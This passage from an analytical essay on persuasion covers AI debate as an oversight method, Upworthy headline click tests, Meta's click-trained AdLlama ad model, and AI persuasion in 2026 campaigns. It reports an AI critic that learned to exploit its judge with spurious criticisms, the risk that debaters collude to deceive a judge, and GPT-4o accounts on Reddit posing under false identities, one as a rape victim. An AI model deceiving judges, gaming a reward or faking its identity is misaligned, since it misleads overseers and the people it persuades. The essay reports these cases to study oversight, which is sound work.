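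The quotation tool could not detect such omissions, but in a debate the opponent can supply the missing line. In 67% of the debates that judges still got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Judge inattention contributed to 25% of the errors.

Khan and colleagues also tested removing the quotations or the arguments. Language-model judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments, because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so even when judges had genuine evidence, adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

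Most debates outside the laboratory have no such tool. Khan and colleagues limit their claims to debates with verifiable evidence, because without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a harder subject than an obscure science fiction story, which few people have an opinion about. They recruited 68 judges with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19, and GPT-4o argued from reference sources. Debates raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

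Even without an opponent, advisers were somewhat more persuasive when they were right. When the adviser was right and the judge had started out wrong, 75% of judges switched to the right answer. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right, 51% switched to the wrong one, so a lone adviser is still dangerous. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser and 8.6% of debates.

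The models in both formats relied mainly on conflicting evidence and seldom on stories, empathy or rapport. But nobody had selected their arguments for persuasive effect, so this shows how GPT-4o usually argues, not what a search for the most persuasive arguments would find.

A listener's own knowledge can partly replace an opposing debater. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models argued equally persuasively for true and false claims when listeners were unsure, but were relatively less persuasive for false claims when listeners were already confident of the truth. In the paper's fourth experiment, humans were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but language models were not, which suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

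### When an opponent doesn't help

The newest test with people had less encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text or special access to the answer. Debate significantly raised human accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

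The debate group started unusually low, so part of its gain may be a return towards 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. By a rough calculation, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores.

Debate helped one language-model judge and hurt another. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Judges that can't follow an argument may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

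The opponent must be capable as well. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The opponent must also be honest enough to be useful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another 2026 experiment, in which a model trained to criticize answers learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, although the answers became more accurate. A criticism can therefore mislead the judge too, if it makes a sound argument look suspicious. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

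Someone reading an advertisement usually has no opponent to point out what it omits, no tool to check its quotations, and little reason to pay close attention. Campaigns that test each message on its own with such readers are therefore selecting messages under conditions much closer to consultancy than to debate. They could instead show each message alongside the best available reply and measure how much it still persuades. Messages that depend on omitted facts would then lose some of their advantage, if the reply supplied those facts and readers noticed them.

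## Field records: headlines and advertisements selected on clicks

Publishers and advertisers have tested messages on readers for years, usually by counting clicks, which websites record automatically. These tests cover hundreds of millions of views, far more than any experiment on attitudes, and they show which kinds of messages get selected when the goal is attention.

### How a headline test works

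The website Upworthy, founded in 2012, became famous for headlines written to spread on social media. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the most promising few went into a test. Visitors reading an Upworthy article saw a sidebar with links to other stories. For one of these stories, software randomly chose which version of the headline and picture each visitor saw, always in the same position on the page. It counted each version's views and clicks, and the version with the highest click-through rate (clicks divided by views) won.

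*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of four headlines about a little girl who points at cartoon children. The winning headline, which ended "it still crushed me", had a click-through rate of 1.10%. The worst, which contained the phrase "something incredibly troubling", had a rate of 0.66%. All four contained at least one word listed as negative in the researchers' dictionary, so negative wording alone can't explain the gap.

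Chance might explain much of the gap between the cartoon headlines. The average headline in the analyzed tests had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. With so few clicks, luck alone typically moves a click rate by about 14% in either direction. At that number of views, the best and worst cartoon headlines would have had roughly 42 and 25 clicks, a gap that four equally good headlines could easily produce. Upworthy's choice of a winner for any one story was therefore unreliable. Researchers can pool thousands of tests from the archive, so they can learn more than the editors could from a single test.

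### Sad words, moral words and long headlines

Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743 tests and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story. These tests included 53,699 headlines, which received 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so a 2.3% increase raises the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 views.

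The analysis seems solid. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two research groups analyzed the Upworthy data separately and submitted papers with almost identical results to the same journal in the same week, then decided to write one paper together.

The table shows how the odds of a click changed when a headline had one standard deviation more of a given feature. The figures come from several analyses of the same tests.

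| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Sad words | +0.7% |
| Angry words | no clear change |
| Complex wording | −0.4% |
| Fearful words | −0.7% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Joyful words | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

Robertson and colleagues predicted that angry and fearful words would attract clicks, but angry words made no clear difference and fearful words reduced clicks. They suggest that anger and fear matter more when people share a story, because sharing is public and clicking is private. In exploratory analyses, more complex emotions such as outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks.

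In psychological experiments, statements seem truer when they are easier to read. Here, simple wording increased clicks slightly, but much less than length did. The effect was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that let the effects of positive and negative words differ between stories.

A negative word can signal that a story is about an injustice, which may be a good reason to read it, so using one doesn't necessarily bypass readers' reasoning. Other differences between headlines may also explain part of the effect on clicks. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, but its writers chose which headlines got negative words, and a headline with "heartbreaking" in it may also reveal a different part of the story.

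Selecting headlines on clicks would favor negative words only slowly. In the examples that Robertson and colleagues print, measured click rates within a test typically vary by about 20%. If half the headlines contain one extra negative word that raises the click rate by 2.3%, the most-clicked of four headlines will contain it about 53% of the time. No editor would notice that from a few dozen tests, but a model trained on the whole archive could detect it.

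### Headlines that hold something back

Upworthy's best-known technique was the curiosity gap, in which a headline withholds enough of the story to make people click. This is a clearer case of exploiting a cognitive bias than negative wording is, because leaving out the point of a story doesn't make it more worth reading.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether curiosity headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine results in *When curiosity gaps backfire*. In three, curiosity headlines did significantly worse than headlines that summarized the story; in two, they did significantly better; and in four, there was no clear difference.

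Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that these experiments had treated a difference of degree as a difference between two types. They scored each Upworthy headline by how concrete its words were. They used ratings in which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and gave names of people, places and organizations a 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of whole headlines.

In 8,977 tests, the effect of a headline's concreteness depended on how concrete the headlines in its test were on average. More concrete headlines got more clicks when the average concreteness score was below 2.58 and fewer when it was above 3.06. For tests with the vaguest headlines, the fitted model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86% for a relatively vague one. For tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the relatively concrete headline and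 1.17% for the relatively vague one.

More detail helped in the range where 9% of the tests fell and hurt in the range where 51% fell. Selecting for clicks would therefore have pushed Upworthy's headlines towards vagueness more often than towards detail, but it would have stopped well short of the vaguest headlines. This suggests that some techniques stop working when a writer takes them too far, so a harder search will settle on the most effective amount instead of always adding more. The balance may differ elsewhere, because Upworthy's visitors may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do.

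A logical check would hardly affect headlines that promise a surprise without saying what it is, because they make almost no claims that a checker could reject.

### From winning headlines to a changed press

The Upworthy tests show only which of several headlines for the same story did better on one website, so they don't establish that testing has made the news more negative. For that to happen, writers would also have to learn from the winning headlines and apply the lesson to later stories.

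Small advantages could add up if each new batch of headlines exactly copied the winners of the last one. A negative word that gave headlines a slight advantage in each round would then spread from half of them to about 77% after ten rounds.

Upworthy doesn't seem to have gone that far. In its archive of tests from January 2013 to April 2015, positive words still slightly outnumbered negative ones in the headlines, at 2.83% of all words compared with 2.62%. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and its editors may have valued that image more than a few extra clicks.

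The press preferred bad news before it had click data. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology portrays human nature, cites earlier newsroom research which found that strongly negative, large and unexpected events rise towards the top of the news. According to the critique, this commercial preference is older than social media, and ranking algorithms now reproduce and often intensify it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points to another incentive. If readers share negative articles more often, journalists benefit from writing more of them, whether or not they test headlines.

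Aubin Le Quéré and Matias write that Upworthy and other publishers widely used curiosity-gap headlines until Facebook changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. Testing may have helped the style spread, but a platform between publishers and readers could make it much less profitable.

Readers may also have tired of the style. Stories that Upworthy published later got fewer clicks. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for each standard deviation later in publication time, a far larger difference than for any feature in the table. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new. The audience may have changed too, since Upworthy was reaching about 50 million people a month in 2014, and casual visitors may have clicked less than early fans.

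A headline test can't detect this kind of decline because it compares versions that readers see during the same period. If every version teases the reader, one will still win even as teasing becomes less effective overall. The editors would have had to follow the same readers for months to see the harm their winning headlines were doing.

### A model trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. The first models behind the tool were trained to imitate curated examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama, which Meta trained using click data.

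The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. The researchers paired these texts and trained a reward model to predict which one in each pair had the higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, to write texts that the reward model scored highly. One penalty kept AdLlama close to its earlier style, and another discouraged long texts, because its ads tended to be too long. Longer headlines had also attracted more clicks at Upworthy.

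34,849 American advertisers used either AdLlama or an imitation model, assigned at random, for ten weeks in 2024. Click rates were about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% interval runs from just under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had also found that a reward model improved persuasion more than imitation did.

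Some of the extra clicks may have come from having more variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations each on average, compared with 16.8 for the other advertisers. This gave Meta's delivery system, which favors the variations that perform best, more to choose from.

The paired texts advertised the same product to the same audience, so the reward model could learn only from differences in wording and emphasis. This resembles choosing among drafts that all use one approved list of facts, where selection acts mostly on style. But emphasis can also be informative, since a text that mentions free delivery gives a better reason to click than one that mentions the company's passion for service. The experiment shows that training on clicks gets more clicks from real people, but it doesn't show how, because the paper's main text doesn't analyze which wording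 AdLlama favored or whether its ads were less accurate.

Two features of the process limited what the training could exploit. First, AdLlama was trained once, on past ads written by people, not on the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the cycle with the model's own ads, which would let it discover new formats but also stranger ways to attract clicks. Second, an advertiser had to approve each text before it ran. Advertisers want clicks but also have to deal with disappointed customers, so they may reject a misleading text that the reward model scored highly.

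### What a click leaves out

Even advertisers use clicks as a substitute for purchases. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are advertisers' real goal but are too rare to measure well. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, an advertiser needs about 50 times as many views to measure the purchase rate with the same relative precision. An ad that attracts curious people who buy nothing can therefore win the test, and this may go unnoticed for a long time.

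The gap is wider for news and politics, where the aim may be to inform people or change their minds. Everyone who sees a concrete headline gets its main point, including the large majority who don't click. Suppose 100,000 people see each of the two headlines in Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's second example. The vague one gets 1,170 clicks and the concrete one 1,060, so a click test would choose the vague one. But if the concrete headline changed the minds of one in 500 of the people who scrolled past it, that would be about 200 people, more than the 110 extra readers the vague one attracted.

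Selecting messages for clicks can therefore favor techniques that selecting for attitude change would reject. A headline that withholds its point attracts attention because it leaves readers uninformed, but a message that never makes its point is unlikely to persuade anyone of it. The Upworthy results are good evidence of what gets people to start reading but poor evidence of which arguments convince them.

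### Strong in experiments, hard to find elsewhere

Attention also became central to a debate about AI persuasion in autumn 2026. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems had been more persuasive than even elite debaters, but participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder.

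DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reports that an Ohio congressional candidate's AI caller phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes in 2024. Nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing that they were talking to an AI volunteer.

By 2026, campaigns were trying text messages in which a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. A person nearly always writes the first message, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). One company advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. The first text works much like a headline, since only the people who respond to it read the arguments.

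Few people reply to campaign texts. The Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that its over 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. The firm told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures can be right only if the typical voter received at least four texts or many replies never became conversations. Both also come from a company that sells the service.

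Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to its chatbots. Even if each of those voters had moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, as people do in experiments, the average change among everyone targeted would have been 0.17 points. A very persuasive chatbot can therefore have almost no effect on an election, even if the experiments measured its persuasiveness correctly.

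Tadepalli goes further and concludes that success at persuading people in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. The main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

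I don't think the election can show that much. A four-point polling error would hide an effect several times larger than advertisements usually have, and any voters persuaded before the last polls would already be counted in them. The spending also measures how campaigns produced their advertisements, not how they chose them. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project of advertisements made at least partly with AI. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Fabricating the video made it cheaper to produce, but it is still an ordinary attack advertisement, and it is little evidence about a chatbot that answers a voter's objections with facts.

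Some of these advertisements may have had another purpose. According to UA.News' *US identifies 220 AI-assisted political ads* (2026), a New York University center thinks such material is probably better at mobilizing supporters or raising money than at changing votes.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, more cautiously puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. But Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The model's accounts appear to have done better than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts also used false identities, and one posed as a rape victim.

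The exception fits Simon's argument, since people who post on ChangeMyView have already offered their attention. It also shows that a persuader outside the laboratory can use claims about its own identity, which readers can't check. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so probably no one will repeat it soon to find out how much the lies contributed.

AI appears to have a modest cost advantage once campaigns pay to reach people. Simon cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. Generating the arguments costs very little, so most of the expense presumably comes from reaching voters.

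If getting people's attention is the main obstacle, campaigns that optimize their messages will probably start by selecting openings that get replies. This would resemble Upworthy's headline tests more than the experiments in which facts persuaded people, and it could favor teasing or alarming openings even if the conversations that follow are full of evidence. A campaign that selected only for the number of replies would have no reason to improve that evidence.

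Low reply rates also make it difficult to test attitude change directly in the field. If 1.7% of voters reply and the chatbot shifts their attitudes by 10 points, the average change among everyone texted is only 0.17 points. To detect that reliably, a campaign that texted a random half of its list would need survey answers from roughly half a million people in each group. It would be much easier to randomize voters after they reply, giving them either the persuasive chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. About 140 people in each group would then be enough to detect the 10-point effect, provided they also answered a survey afterwards.
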